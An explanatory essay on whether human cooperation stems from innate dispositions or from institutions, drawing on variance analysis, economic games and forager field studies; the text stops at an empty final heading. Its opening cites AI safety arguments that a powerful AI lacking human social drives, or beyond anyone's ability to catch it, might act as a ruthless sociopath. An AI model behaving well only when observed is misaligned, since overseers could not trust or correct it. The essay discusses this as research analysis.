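# Is human cooperativeness a property of brains or of institutions and environments?

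## What the question means and how evidence can answer it

Human cooperativeness is people's willingness to give something up to benefit others. People share food with neighbours and keep promises that have become inconvenient, but they also defraud, enslave and kill one another. Anthropologists, economists and psychologists disagree about how much cooperation comes from individual minds and how much from the rules, reputations and balances of power around them.

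People who work on AI safety also debate this question. Some say humans prove that a mind can care about others, so designers might copy whatever makes humans care. Others reply that people behave well because they live among equals who can punish them, and that a very powerful machine would have no equals.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make a hypothetical "brain-like AI" safe (an AI that would learn by algorithms similar to those of the human brain), has argued both sides. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) has an imaginary optimist observe that practically none of the minds anyone has met is a ruthless sociopath. He answers that evolution gave humans social instincts, which a goal-pursuing AI would lack unless programmers worked out how to supply them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he debates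 with himself whether such instincts would be enough. His inner pessimist holds that the wish for approval makes people cooperate when they have comparable power and can catch and shame each other, but would fail in a being that nobody could catch. His inner optimist answers that people also take pride in being honest. Byrnes concludes that some motives survive extreme differences of power, but only under particular conditions.

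Other writers put more weight on the environment. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, observe that norms and institutions make it tolerably safe to delegate work to other people, and that AI systems operate without those constraints. Everyday life has examples that support each view. People have enormous power over both small children and farm animals, and while parents mostly love their children, most people give little thought to how farm animals live.

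### Dispositions, institutions and the norms people carry with them

A *disposition* is whatever a person carries from one setting to another, including instincts, temperament, and habits. An *institution* is a set of shared rules together with whatever makes people follow them, which may be a court or just gossip. *Social scaffolding* is everything outside the individual that supports cooperation, including institutions, reputation, repeated contact with the same people, and the presence of others of similar power.

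A *norm* is a shared expectation about how one ought to act, and a *sanction* is a penalty that others impose on someone who breaks a norm or rule. Some norms work without sanctions. A person follows an *internalised norm* even when nobody could find out if they broke it, as when a passenger buys a ticket on an empty tram with no chance of meeting an inspector.

Internalised norms are hard to attribute to either brains or environments alone. The passenger's honesty is a disposition, because she keeps it when she travels to the next city, but it may also owe a great deal to where she grew up. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that shared judgments and cooperative norms organise human societies and shape how individuals behave. If so, institutions produce much of what is in people's heads. Yet taking in a norm also requires a suitable kind of brain. In Byrnes's account, an innate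 liking for the approval of people one admires leads humans to adopt norms and be proud of keeping them. A disposition therefore need not be inborn, and evidence that people behave well when alone does not settle where the good behaviour came from.

### Why there is no single percentage

Researchers publish numbers that look like a division of cooperativeness into, say, 40 per cent brain and 60 per cent environment. Most of these numbers are shares of *variance*, which measures how widely a set of numbers spreads. Variance is the average of the squared distances between each number and the set's average.

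An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose half the people in a town are steady and half are wary. Each person gets 20 coins and may put any number of them into a common fund. In the unwatched setting nobody learns who gave what, while in the watched setting the neighbours see every contribution.

| Coins contributed, out of 20 | Unwatched | Watched |
|---|---|---|
| Steady person | 12 | 16 |
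| Wary person | 4 | 16 |

A researcher who studies only the unwatched setting sees one kind of person contribute 12 and the other contribute 4. All the variance is between the two kinds, so the researcher reports that character explains 100 per cent of it. A colleague who studies only the watched setting sees everyone contribute 16, so there is no variance to explain.

Now suppose researchers observe both settings equally often. The four numbers average 12, and their variance is 24. Steady people average 14 and wary people 10, each 2 coins from the overall average, so differences between persons account for 2² = 4 of the 24. The settings average 8 and 16, each 4 coins from the overall average, so they account for 4² = 16. The last 4 is *interaction*, which arises because being watched raises a wary person's contribution by 12 coins and a steady person's by only 4. Adding a person effect to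 a setting effect cannot reproduce that difference. Persons now explain 4/24 of the variance, or about 17 per cent.

Other mixtures of settings give other answers:

| Observations from the unwatched setting | Total variance | Share due to persons |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.0 | 100% |
| 90% | 20.2 | 64% |
| 50% | 24.0 | 17% |
| 10% | 7.4 | 2% |

Nobody in the town differs from one row to the next. Only the researcher's itinerary does.

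In 1974 the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued against using a trait's heritability (the share of its variance associated with genetic differences) to judge how far a change of environment could alter it. His paper, *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006), gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick does not measure who contributed more. Genes and environments combine like mortar and bricks, and so do dispositions and institutions.

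According to Lewontin, scientists get around this problem by answering a different question, almost without noticing. They cannot divide a person's height between genes and environment, so they divide up the *differences* in height across a population. The result depends on which genotypes and environments were in the sample, and a different mixture would give a different result even if every causal relation stayed the same. Variance shares from repeated laboratory games and heritability estimates from twins both have this limit.

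Removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. In the town where 10 per cent of observations come from the unwatched setting, the total variance is 7.4. If the neighbours stop watching altogether, the setting no longer varies, but the total variance rises to 16. Lewontin found the same effect with genes, where fixing the environment at a point where genotypes differ sharply makes the population more varied.

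He also warned that an effect statisticians credit to the person may work through the person's environment. Genes affect skin colour, and employers discriminate by skin colour, which lowers income. A standard analysis would then show that economic success is heritable. A cooperative reputation could seem heritable for a similar reason, if people treat someone well because of a family name or a face and that person responds in kind.

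### What everyone shares

The most important consequence here is that a trait everyone has to the same degree explains none of the variance between people, even when cooperation depends on it. Suppose steady and wary people equally hate the thought of their neighbours' contempt, and that this is the only reason being watched raises contributions. Without that trait, the average contribution in the watched setting would fall from 16 to 8, the unwatched level.

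A trait may show little genetic variance because genes hardly affect it, or because everyone in the population carries the same versions of the genes that affect it. Lewontin pointed out that analysis of variance cannot distinguish these two cases.

The same reasoning applies to institutions. If every volunteer in a set of experiments grew up under working courts and compulsory schooling, those institutions explain none of the differences among the volunteers, even if they did much to shape them all. Settings can therefore explain most of the variance in cooperation even if the human brain plays a large role, since the institutions may work only on creatures that care about reputation, feel shame and fear pain. Such a finding doesn't show that the same institutions would work on a mind without those traits.

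Lewontin concluded that estimating such shares had no practical use in human genetics, except where the effects of genes and environments simply add up. In the invented town, steady people would then give, for instance, 4 coins more than wary people in every setting, so a difference measured in one place would hold in another. *Diversity and its causes* (Shen and Feldman, 2022) treats the 1974 paper as part of Lewontin's longer fight against biological determinism. His verdict is harsher than the argument needs. A forecaster can still make modest use of a share of variance to judge how much it helps to know who someone is, within the range of settings that the researchers sampled.

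Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, makes a different criticism, that Lewontin's own examples blur the line between an observed effect and the measurable factor behind it. The invented town is open to the same criticism. The label "watched" doesn't specify whether people give more because they fear gossip, hope for praise, or are reminded by an onlooker of a norm they already hold.

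### Behaviour functions and the two comparisons that reveal them

Lewontin wanted researchers to study the *norm of reaction*, a table of the trait that each genotype develops in each environment. This "norm" is unrelated to social norms. The counterpart for cooperation is the *behaviour function*, which describes how a given person's behaviour changes with the setting. In the invented town, the steady person's function is 12 unwatched and 16 watched, and the wary person's is 4 unwatched and 16 watched. These two functions contain all the information in the table of variance shares, and they can also be used to make predictions for any mixture of settings.

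Lewontin noted that nobody can measure a complete norm of reaction for a complex human trait, because that would require raising the same genotype many times in different environments. Behaviour functions are easier to measure, at least in part, because researchers can observe how adults change their behaviour when they move from an office to an army or from one country to another.

Two comparisons are useful. One follows the same people through different settings, which means reading along a row of the first table. If their behaviour changes sharply, something in the setting changed it. This evidence is weaker because people often choose their settings and several things tend to change at once. A person who moves to a city with honest police may also have found a better job there.

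The other comparison puts different people in the same setting. If they behave differently, they brought something with them, which might be innate temperament or an internalised norm from home. This comparison alone cannot separate the two. The setting may also be less uniform than it looks, because newcomers and long-serving employees in the same firm do not deal with the same colleagues.

Neither comparison can replace the other. A researcher who observes only the town's wary people, in both settings, will conclude that watching makes a difference of 12 coins, and will be badly wrong about their steady neighbours.

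### Settings that no human has faced

Both comparisons rely on settings that people have actually been in, but an *upload* (a hypothetical computer emulation of a particular person's mind) or a brain-like AI with human-like drives might be far more powerful than everyone around it and beyond anyone's ability to punish. Human rulers have come close to this, but even the most absolute of them needed guards and had to sleep. Byrnes adds that human instincts have always operated in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed, so the same drives might not produce the same behaviour in a machine.

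Two behaviour functions can agree in every situation anyone has observed and still differ in others, which makes them hard to tell apart. Byrnes uses himself as an example. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. In ordinary life there is nearly always some small chance of being caught, so a man who is honest out of pride may act the same for decades as one who is honest out of a faint fear of exposure. Their behaviour would differ only where exposure had become impossible.

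Byrnes thinks pride is the larger part of it in his own case, since he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public when he is confident he is right. This is one person's introspection, and he says his experience may not be typical.

Biology gives some reason for caution about extrapolating far beyond the observed range of environments. Lewontin describes traits that vary little across the environments a species has commonly lived in and much more outside them. He also replots measurements of fruit-fly larvae's survival at three temperatures. Many genetic lines change rank as the temperature changes, so a line that survives well at one temperature can survive poorly at another. Larval survival is very different from honesty, but if cooperation behaves at all like this, most people's decency in ordinary circumstances is little evidence of how alike they would be with unlimited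 power.

### Three games

Much of the evidence on cooperation comes from games that people play in laboratories for real money. Three of them recur.

In the *dictator game*, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much, if any, to give to another, usually anonymous, player. The recipient must accept the decision. A player who cared only about money would keep everything.

The *ultimatum game* gives the recipient a veto. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money. If the other accepts, both are paid accordingly, and if the other rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, and a selfish proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. Generous offers are harder to interpret here than in the dictator game, because a selfish proposer who fears rejection will also make them. The veto is a small social incentive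 to be generous, and comparing one person's choices in the two games roughly shows how much of that person's generosity depends on it.

In the *public goods game*, each of *n* players receives an endowment *E* and chooses a contribution *c* to a common pot. The experimenter enlarges the pot and divides it equally among all the players, whatever each one put in. Player *i* ends up with

*payoff of i* = *E* − *cᵢ* + *m* × (*c₁* + *c₂* + … + *cₙ*)

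where *m* is the amount that each player gets back for every coin in the pot. Experimenters set *m* below 1, so that a contributor loses money on each coin, and set *n* × *m* above 1, so that the group as a whole gains.

Suppose four players have 20 coins each and *m* = 0.4. If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 coins and each player receives 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the free rider gets 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, while the contributors get 24 each. Whatever the others do, each coin contributed costs the giver 0.6 coins and brings the group a net gain of 0.6. Experimenters can then add conditions one at a time, for instance by letting the same people play repeatedly or by letting players pay to punish free riders.

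### Whether games predict behaviour outside the laboratory

These games appeal to researchers because everyone faces the same rules and stakes, so an experimenter can change one thing and see what follows. The main doubt is whether people's choices in the games have much to do with how they behave elsewhere. Laboratory players know they are being studied, and they are usually spending money that an experimenter has just given them, on a stranger they know nothing about.

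Considerable evidence supports this doubt. In *On the external validity of social preference games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019) compared the same participants' choices in a variety of games with their behaviour in the field and their own reports of past behaviour, and found that the games explained both poorly. In the earlier studies they reviewed, the average correlation between laboratory and field behaviour was 0.14, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and only 39.7 per cent of the correlations were statistically significant.

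A later experiment helps explain why. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, recruited 440 people, mostly students, at a university in Barcelona. Most played some version of the dictator game. A few days later they came back for unrelated tasks and left with €15 in notes and small change. On the way out they crossed a square where a woman with a collection bucket asked them to donate to a charity. They did not know she was part of the study. About half of them gave nothing.

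Giving in the standard dictator game correlated with these donations at only 0.21. The experimenters then made the game more like the square, one feature at a time. Replacing the anonymous student recipient with a charity did not raise the correlation. Having players earn their money through a dull typing task raised it to 0.58, and having an assistant ask for the donation face to face, at the laboratory door, raised it to 0.65. Different participants played most of the versions, but donations in the square looked similar in every group, including people who had played no game.

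A correlation of 0.65 between two single acts is high, and it is evidence that people have some stable disposition. That disposition was narrow, though. A few weeks later the participants received an email about volunteering for charities, and Wang and Navarro-Martinez recorded who clicked through and showed interest. The more realistic games predicted this no better than chance. The donations in the square did not predict it either, and across 366 people the two kinds of real-life behaviour correlated at 0.02.

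If, as that last figure suggests, giving to a collector does not predict interest in volunteering, we can hardly expect a laboratory game to predict both. There may be no single "cooperativeness" for the games to measure. But the figure probably overstates the case against a general disposition to cooperate, because one click on one email is a crude measure, most participants ignored the message, and a disposition too weak to detect in single acts could still show in a person's conduct over a year.

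A game that poorly predicts how individuals behave elsewhere can still show how a change in the rules affects average behavior. For example, it can be a bad guide to which students will give to charity but correctly show that contributions rise on average when players can punish one another. Only predicting who will give requires a ranking of people that holds across settings. The effect of punishment still needs checking outside the laboratory, where people may argue about who deserves it and those punished can retaliate.

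## Sharing in Hadza and Agta camps

Some hunter-gatherers change neighbours so often that researchers can observe the same person in very different groups. The Hadza of northern Tanzania live in camps of about 30 people. The whole camp moves every four to eight weeks, usually in search of food or water, and anyone may leave for another camp at any time. They have few possessions, so moving is easy.

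*Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change* (Smith, Larroucau and colleagues, 2018) uses this mobility to examine whether generosity stays with a person or changes with the camp. The researchers visited 56 camps in 2010, 2013, 2014 and 2016. There, 383 people played a public goods game, 137 of them in two or more of those years.

### The honey game

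Smith (2019), in *Hadza Hunter-Gatherers And The Evolution Of Human Cooperation*, describes how the public goods game was played with honey, a food the Hadza prize. Each player sat in a vehicle, out of sight of the camp, with four straws of honey, and could put any number of them into a closed cardboard box and keep the rest. The researcher added three straws for every one donated, and later divided the contents equally among all the adults in the camp who had played, so *m* in the game's formula was 4/*n*. With ten players, each donated straw returned 0.4 of a straw to the donor and 3.6 straws in total to the other nine. On average, players gave 56 per cent of their honey.

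In all four years, members of the same camp gave more similar amounts than chance would produce, which the researchers estimated by shuffling the contributions among the camps a thousand times. Differences between camps accounted for 24 to 39 per cent of the variance in contributions (the *group-level share of variance*).

This clustering could have arisen because generous people gathered in the same camps or because people became alike after they arrived. Data from a single visit cannot distinguish these explanations, but data from repeated visits can, because on average only 21.9 per cent of a person's campmates in one study year were still with them in the next. If generosity is a stable trait, someone who gave all four straws in 2013 should tend to give a lot in 2014, even among new campmates. If it depends on the people around them, the amount they give should follow what their new campmates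 give.

How much people gave tracked their current campmates' giving more closely than their own past giving. Each extra straw a person had given in the previous study year predicted 0.00 extra straws in the current one (standard error 0.09), while each extra straw in their current campmates' average predicted 0.50 extra straws (standard error 0.16). After Smith adjusted for age, sex, family and exposure to markets, the figure for campmates fell to 0.36 and the figure for past giving stayed near zero. People who gave more than their campmates in one study year were also no more likely to do so in the next.

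### Why generous people do not seem to seek each other out

Many biologists explain human cooperation by *partner choice*. On this theory, cooperative people choose one another as partners and leave the selfish to deal with each other, so they benefit from cooperating. The theory requires that people differ in lasting ways, because there is little point in choosing a generous neighbour who may not be generous next year. People must also choose partners based on those differences.

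The Hadza results count against both requirements. The researchers found no consistency from year to year, and people who gave more honey did not keep more of their campmates. If anything, they kept slightly fewer. Across 18,126 pairs of people, those who had given similar amounts were no more likely than others to live together later.

Smith also had ninety-four Hadza rank their campmates' character. They agreed that generosity and hard work make a good person, but disagreed about which of their campmates were generous. They had only a weak preference for living with generous people and a stronger one for living with good hunters. Smith suggests that if everyone shares because others expect it, people's ability to share may matter more than their willingness.

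The evidence on moving is incomplete because nobody in the camp saw how much honey anyone gave in the game. People could have chosen neighbours by that generosity only if it matched generosity they could see in daily life. The rankings partly fill this gap because they concern behaviour that campmates had witnessed.

### How much the zero means

Hadza people may still have lasting differences in generosity, despite the estimate of zero. Given its standard error, the true figure could be almost 0.2, and even a small figure is compatible with a substantial disposition. Suppose that a tenth of the variance in single decisions came from stable differences between people and the rest from independent chance. Two decisions by the same person would then correlate at only 0.1, which this study could easily have missed, but the average of 50 decisions would correlate with the average of another 50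 at about 0.85. Laboratory studies of Western players, which usually leave less time between games, have found small to moderate consistency.

The comparison between people's past behaviour and their current campmates was also uneven. The researchers measured a person's past generosity by one old decision, but the camp's generosity by the average of several people's current decisions, which cancels out much of the noise.

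The half-straw estimate needs caution for a different reason. It measures the same clustering from an individual member's side, so anything that makes campmates alike would produce it, including a good week's hunting. In 2013, 76 of the players also bet honey on a gamble with even odds, and their bets clustered by camp too. Shared luck might make campmates gamble alike, but a norm about sharing probably would not. After the researchers adjusted for the bets, differences between camps still accounted for 28 per cent of the variance in contributions. That is only just above 26 per cent, the level that random shuffling exceeded one time in twenty.

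The study is therefore better evidence against sorting than for the influence of neighbours' norms. Something about the current camp affected how much people shared, but we can't tell from the honey game whether it was a local habit of sharing or having enough to eat.

### Rice among the Agta

The Agta of the Philippines also forage and move between camps, but some of their camps are much more stable than others. In *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, Daniel Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2016) compared 18 Agta camps. Each of 290 players saw their own photograph and those of up to ten campmates, and received as many tokens as there were campmates pictured. Each token stood for 125 grams of rice. The player placed the tokens one by one on their own picture or someone else's.

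On average, players kept 62.6 per cent of the rice. The average was 26.8 per cent in the most generous camp, while everyone in the least generous camp kept everything. Differences between camps accounted for 42.9 per cent of the variance. In a second game, each campmate's picture started with one or two tokens on it, which the player could take. Differences between camps accounted for 28.1 per cent of the variance in that game.

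The researchers measured the stability of 11 camps on a scale from 0 (complete turnover) to 1 (no change). Their model predicts that a camp with no turnover would give away 67.7 percentage points more of its rice than one with complete turnover. The observed camps ranged only from 0.12 to 0.79, and across that range the predicted difference is about 45 points.

Stable membership gives people time to repay one another, and in the first game players favoured campmates who also gave to them. To see whether the same was true in daily life, the researchers spent 103 days in six camps asking each household which others it had given food to and received food from. In three camps, households tended to receive food from those they gave to. These camps had an average stability of 0.57, against 0.28 in the other three, where reciprocity was weaker. People in the reciprocal camps also kept less rice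 in the game, 68.2 per cent against 90.5, so behaviour in the game matched behaviour outside it in this study.

Whether stability caused the sharing is less certain. Stable camps were mostly closer to town, with its churches, schools, clinics and paid work. Smith, Dyble and colleagues argue that these institutions encourage people to settle, and that settling then changes how they share. Eleven camps are too few to test this properly. Sharing could also cause stability, if people leave camps where their neighbours are stingy. The Hadza researchers followed individuals from camp to camp, but nobody did this with the Agta, so some of the 42.9 per cent may reflect differences in who lived where.

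Material circumstances mattered too. People in camps that were harvesting rice gave away about 20 percentage points more, and people with no rice in store kept nearly 10 points more. Giving is a smaller sacrifice for people who have plenty, whatever their norms.

### Demand sharing

In the less stable Agta camps people gave less, but they also took more, so food could still move between households. Anthropologists call this *demand sharing*. People who have less ask for a share or take one, and the owner gives way without expecting repayment. A hunter with a large carcass may give in because refusing his neighbours would cause more trouble than the extra meat is worth, and an observer who recorded only where the food went might mistake this for generosity.

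The results of the Agta's taking game fit this pattern. Players took mainly from those who had more. The odds that a player took from a campmate with two tokens were nearly 11 times the odds for a campmate with one. Players did not favour people who had spared them, as they would have under reciprocity.

A later Hadza experiment tested whether people would equalise food if nobody was there to demand it. In *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025) gave 117 adults either more or less food than an anonymous campmate, and let them give or take food in private. Among those who started with more, 40.9 per cent gave some away and 30 per cent took even more. Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer 'Egalitarianism' Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026) reports that 58.8 per cent of those who started with less took some. They often took more than they needed to make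 the shares equal. The most common choice in both cases was to take everything. The food ended up fairly evenly divided only when the participant had started with less.

Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes, one of the anthropologists who ran the experiment, told Baylor that when a Hadza has a big pile of food, the people around him will tell him he must share it. If everyone demands a share, food can end up evenly spread even though few people are aiming for that.

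Pressure does not explain all Hadza generosity. Two in five of the better-off players gave something away when no one could demand it, and in the honey game people privately gave more than half of what they had. The games also differed in what giving achieved. A donated honey straw became four, whereas the later experiment only moved food from one person to another. Someone may gladly give up a little to make the whole camp better off without wanting equal shares.

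Not all foragers share on demand. Polly Wiessner observed that the Ju/'hoansi of Botswana and Namibia shared food as a matter of course, and complained more about being neglected in general than about any particular meal.

### Enforcing norms without a state

In *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, Wiessner (2005) analysed notes on 308 conversations from 1974 and 1996–97. Criticism came up in 56 per cent of them and praise in 7 per cent. People praised generosity once. Wiessner's explanation is that thanking someone for sharing treats it as a favour, which creates a debt and raises the giver above the receiver.

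Most punishment was verbal. Of the 171 conversations that included criticism, 22 per cent involved joking, mocking or mime, 41 per cent open complaint and 35 per cent harsh criticism. Only four included violence. The offender was usually present or within earshot, and sometimes one person complained loudly enough at night to be heard across the camp. The criticism implied a threat that others would stop sharing. When one man who had behaved like a "big shot" ignored the jokes about him, people criticised him more harshly, and he eventually slaughtered one of his few cows and shared the meat.

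Every camp had able adults who produced much less than others, but people rarely scolded them for laziness. Instead, others thought less of them, and they had fewer chances to marry and fewer exchange partners. This informal enforcement through reputation requires very little from the enforcers.

Criticism often failed, too. In 39 per cent of cases the target did not visibly respond, and Wiessner estimates that only a third of those complaints changed anyone's behaviour. Her percentages are rough, because she did not sample the conversations at random and one offence could set off several of them, but they make it doubtful that criticism alone keeps people sharing.

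Upbringing probably explains some of this sharing. Glowacki and Lew-Levy (2022), in *How small-scale societies achieve large-scale cooperation*, note that San parents in the Kalahari encourage eight-month-old babies when they hand objects to others, and that Hadza children share food from about the age of three. Among adults, gossip, criticism and avoidance reinforce these lessons, while severe sanctions are rare. People raised this way may have internalised the norm of sharing and keep to it when they move to another camp.

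### Keeping would-be leaders down

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that foragers want status and power but remain equal because the rest of the group joins together to stop anyone who tries to gain them. This reverses the usual hierarchy, in which a few dominant individuals control the group. Boehm also claimed that killing bullies over many generations made humans less antisocial, but this is a claim about evolution and needs different evidence.

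Wiessner's notes include 29 cases of this levelling in which people were criticised for big-shot behaviour, all involving coalitions of at least three people. People whom the Ju/'hoansi considered strong, often skilled hunters, healers or mediators, drew about twice as much criticism as average people did. Many took the mockery in good humour, and some made fools of themselves to appear ordinary.

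In *Fiercely Egalitarian*, Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025) looked for practices that prevent domination in 543 passages of ethnography about four African peoples, the Hadza, San, Mbuti and Okiek. The Hadza, San and Mbuti formed coalitions against people who tried to dominate. The Mbuti ridiculed anyone who set himself up as a leader, and the !Kung, a San people, used their word for "chief" to mock people. Followers could also leave a person who tried to rule them. The Okiek, who inherit beehives and livestock, relied on fewer of these practices.

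Other foragers are far from equal. In an initial worldwide search, Thomson and colleagues found more descriptions of hierarchy than of egalitarianism. They then chose African groups, partly because these are among the most egalitarian known. Critics of the view that early humans were all mobile and equal point to foragers who settled, stored food and differed markedly in rank.

Among some !Kung San who stopped moving, centralised leaders and differences in wealth emerged. Settlement also brought stored food, competition over territory and narrower sharing networks, so becoming less able to leave easily was only one of several changes.

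## Fairness in fifteen small-scale societies

Many people in large societies treat strangers fairly even when they could get away with cheating them. If a Hadza hunter keeps too much meat, campmates who know him well will complain, but a cattle dealer at a large market can cheat a buyer and never see him again.

To look for an explanation, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich led two projects that ran the same games in very different places. In the first, people in places with more trade made higher offers in the ultimatum game. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues, 2010) reported the second, which kept five of the original populations, replaced the other ten, and added games and a better measure of trade. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* counts 24 societies across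 the two projects.

### Three games for a day's wage

The second project involved 2,148 people in 15 populations, including the Hadza, gardeners in New Guinea and the Amazon, Kenyan herders, Colombian fishers, and wage workers in Accra and Missouri. Researchers mostly chose adults at random, taught each one the rules separately and checked that they understood. The stake was one day's local wage, so that it would matter about equally everywhere.

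Players did not know who their partners were. They played the dictator game, the ultimatum game (with responders deciding in advance which offers to refuse) and the *third-party punishment game*. In the third-party punishment game, one player divides a stake with a partner who has no say, while an onlooker receives a separate sum worth half the stake. The onlooker may give up a fifth of that sum to fine the divider three times the amount given up. If the stake is $100 and the divider keeps $90, the onlooker can pay $10 to cut the $90 to $60, but gains nothing by doing so.

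The researchers measured *market integration* as the share of its calories that a household bought rather than grew, hunted or fished, averaged over each community. The Hadza bought none of their food, the Samburu herders of Kenya bought 69 per cent, and the workers in Accra and Missouri bought all of it.

Offers were higher in communities that bought more of their food:

| Game | Lowest population average (% of stake) | Highest population average (% of stake) | Predicted rise from buying no food to buying all of it |
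|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 26 | 47 | 17 points |
| Ultimatum | 25 | 51 | 10 points |
| Third-party punishment | 20 | 43 | 11 points |

These predictions hold constant the players' religion, age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size.

Market integration, measured by how much food a community buys, accounted for 52 per cent of the variance in the 15 populations' average dictator offers. Averaging removes the differences between members of the same population. When Henrich and colleagues analysed individual offers instead, market integration and all the other variables together explained only about 10 per cent of the variance. Market integration therefore predicts a community's average offer much better than it predicts any one member's offer.

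Fear of punishment does not seem to explain the pattern. Nobody can punish a stingy player in the dictator game, where the association with markets was strongest. In the other two games, the association stayed the same after the researchers controlled for how willing each population was to punish. People in market societies may therefore have internalised a norm of fairness to strangers.

### World religions, community size and punishment

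Henrich and colleagues also expected Christianity and Islam to encourage fairness beyond the local group, through shared rituals and the threat of hell. Christians and Muslims offered about 6 points more than other players in the dictator game and 10 points more in the ultimatum game, but no more in the third-party game. The evidence is weak, because 89 per cent of the players belonged to one of these religions and the rest lived in only a few of the populations. When the researchers allowed for differences between continents, the association with religion disappeared but the association with markets remained. The researchers call any conclusion about religion tentative.

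Members of larger communities tended to punish low offers more. For each responder and onlooker, the researchers recorded the lowest offer that the player would let pass. Their model predicts that the most common response in a community of 50 people is to let every offer pass, even an offer of nothing, while in a community of 5,000 it is to punish anything less than an equal split.

Their explanation is that reputation works well only in small groups. Everyone in a Ju/'hoansi camp knew who had been stingy, but few people in a town of several thousand know who cheated whom. Fairness in the town therefore depends more on people who will punish a stranger at their own expense.

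This account fits the data, but the two largest communities were both farming villages in Kenya, so the evidence for the upper end of the size range comes from few places. More punishment does not necessarily mean more cooperation, since players in some cities also punish those who contribute most. Even in this project, dividers usually offered less when an onlooker could fine them than in the plain dictator game, and Henrich and colleagues did not explain why.

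### What innate psychology leaves unexplained

People in small communities offered less to anonymous partners than city people did, and they punished less. The project was partly a test of a rival theory, that people are kind to strangers by mistake. According to this theory, natural selection gave our ancestors instincts suited to small groups, where nearly everyone they met was a relative or someone they would meet again, and those instincts misfire in a city. If that fully explained kindness to strangers, people in small communities should have treated an anonymous partner about as well as city people did.

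Henrich and colleagues conclude that "modern prosociality is not solely the product of an innate psychology" and that norms and institutions built up over the past 10,000 years also contribute. On their account, institutions harness and extend innate psychology.

The word "solely" matters because comparing populations cannot show how much human brains contribute, since all the populations have them. Even the population with the lowest average gave about a quarter of a day's wage to an anonymous person who could do nothing in return. These people buy almost no food, so markets can hardly explain that much giving. An innate concern for others or local norms of sharing might explain it.

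### Whether markets make people fairer

Markets and offers could be associated because people who already trust strangers find it easier to trade with them. Markets also tend to develop alongside towns, schools and courts, any of which might make people fairer.

A historical accident in Ethiopia helps distinguish between these explanations. Emperor Menelik conquered the Arsi Oromo, who had no towns or markets, and around 1900 he built military camps on their land. He chose sites that were easy to defend, and after he died the camps became weekly livestock markets. The locations of the markets therefore had little to do with the character of the people nearby. Rustagi (2024), in *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules*, compared people from the same clan who attend the same market but live at different walking distances from it. Families there rarely move, because they believe their ancestors'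 spirits protect those who stay.

People who lived closer to the market were more willing to match a generous partner's contribution in an anonymous, one-off public goods game. Outside the game, for every extra 1.1 hours' walk from the market, people spent seven fewer hours a month guarding their community's forest against outsiders, and their community was 21 percentage points less likely to have written rules against overgrazing.

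Rustagi's explanation depends on what people trade. A seller knows more than a buyer about the health of a cow, and the state is too weak to settle disputes. Families far from a market avoid the problem by selling to people they know. Those nearby often deal with strangers, but the Oromo announce their clan when they greet one another, so a cheated buyer's community can refuse to trade with the seller's whole clan. People near markets therefore learn to be honest with strangers, and they apply the same habit in the game.

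If this is right, living near a market where buyers can easily check the goods should make no difference. Rustagi looked at markets that mainly sell aluminium utensils and polyester cloth, and found that distance from them predicted neither cooperation nor rules. The share of calories a household buys is therefore only a rough measure of how much it needs to trust the people it trades with, because someone who buys all her food at a supermarket hardly needs to trust anyone.

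Posch and Raz found similar evidence in the United States. In *Doux Commerce*, they used the spread of railways between 1850 and 1920 to study counties whose access to markets improved. Tolerance and trust in strangers increased in these counties, and people relied less on cooperation with kin. They also found that migrants who moved to more commercial places changed quickly, especially if they were exposed to commerce themselves. The migrants' rapid change is hard to explain by the idea that fair-minded people built the markets, although those who chose to move may have been unusually ready to change.

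Other findings are less favourable. *Market integration and pro-social behaviour in rural Liberia* reports no robust link between market integration and giving in the dictator game. It also reports that people more involved in markets made lower offers in the ultimatum game, and they seem to have bargained more strategically.

A randomised trial is the best protection against reverse causation. Sievert, Nunn and colleagues (2026) report one from 300 Congolese villages in *How Market Access Shapes Wellbeing and Values*. They gave people free motorcycle transport to a large urban market one day a week for six months. Nine months after the scheme, household incomes were 16 per cent higher, but people were less satisfied with their lives and thought religious faith less important. The abstract reports changes in values about faith, hard work and saving, but not about fairness to strangers. Six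 months may also be too short for a new norm to take hold. But if markets weaken religion, the two institutions that Henrich and colleagues expected to support fairness may partly work against each other.

### What players think the game is about

Participants in the experiment divide a day's wage from a foreign visitor with someone they cannot identify, which people almost never do in ordinary life. They have to interpret this unfamiliar situation, and may do so differently in different places. Low offers could therefore reflect confusion, or a belief that people should share food but keep cash.

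Henrich and colleagues found no sign that differences in understanding affected the offers. The use of cash does not seem to be a problem either. In *Money, Food, and Daily Life Objects Are Similarly Shared*, Sorokowski, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues (2017) had 85 Poles and 109 Tsimane', forager-gardeners of the Bolivian Amazon, each play the dictator game with either money, food or everyday objects. People in both groups shared all three similarly.

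Part of the objection is valid, and Henrich and colleagues accept it. They think a player who knows nothing about the partner falls back on local norms for dealing with people outside lasting relationships. If so, their games measure fairness to strangers, which they wanted to study, but not generosity in general. A forager who offers little in the game may give away most of a carcass the next day, when his neighbours ask for it.

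### Two neighbourhoods in Newcastle

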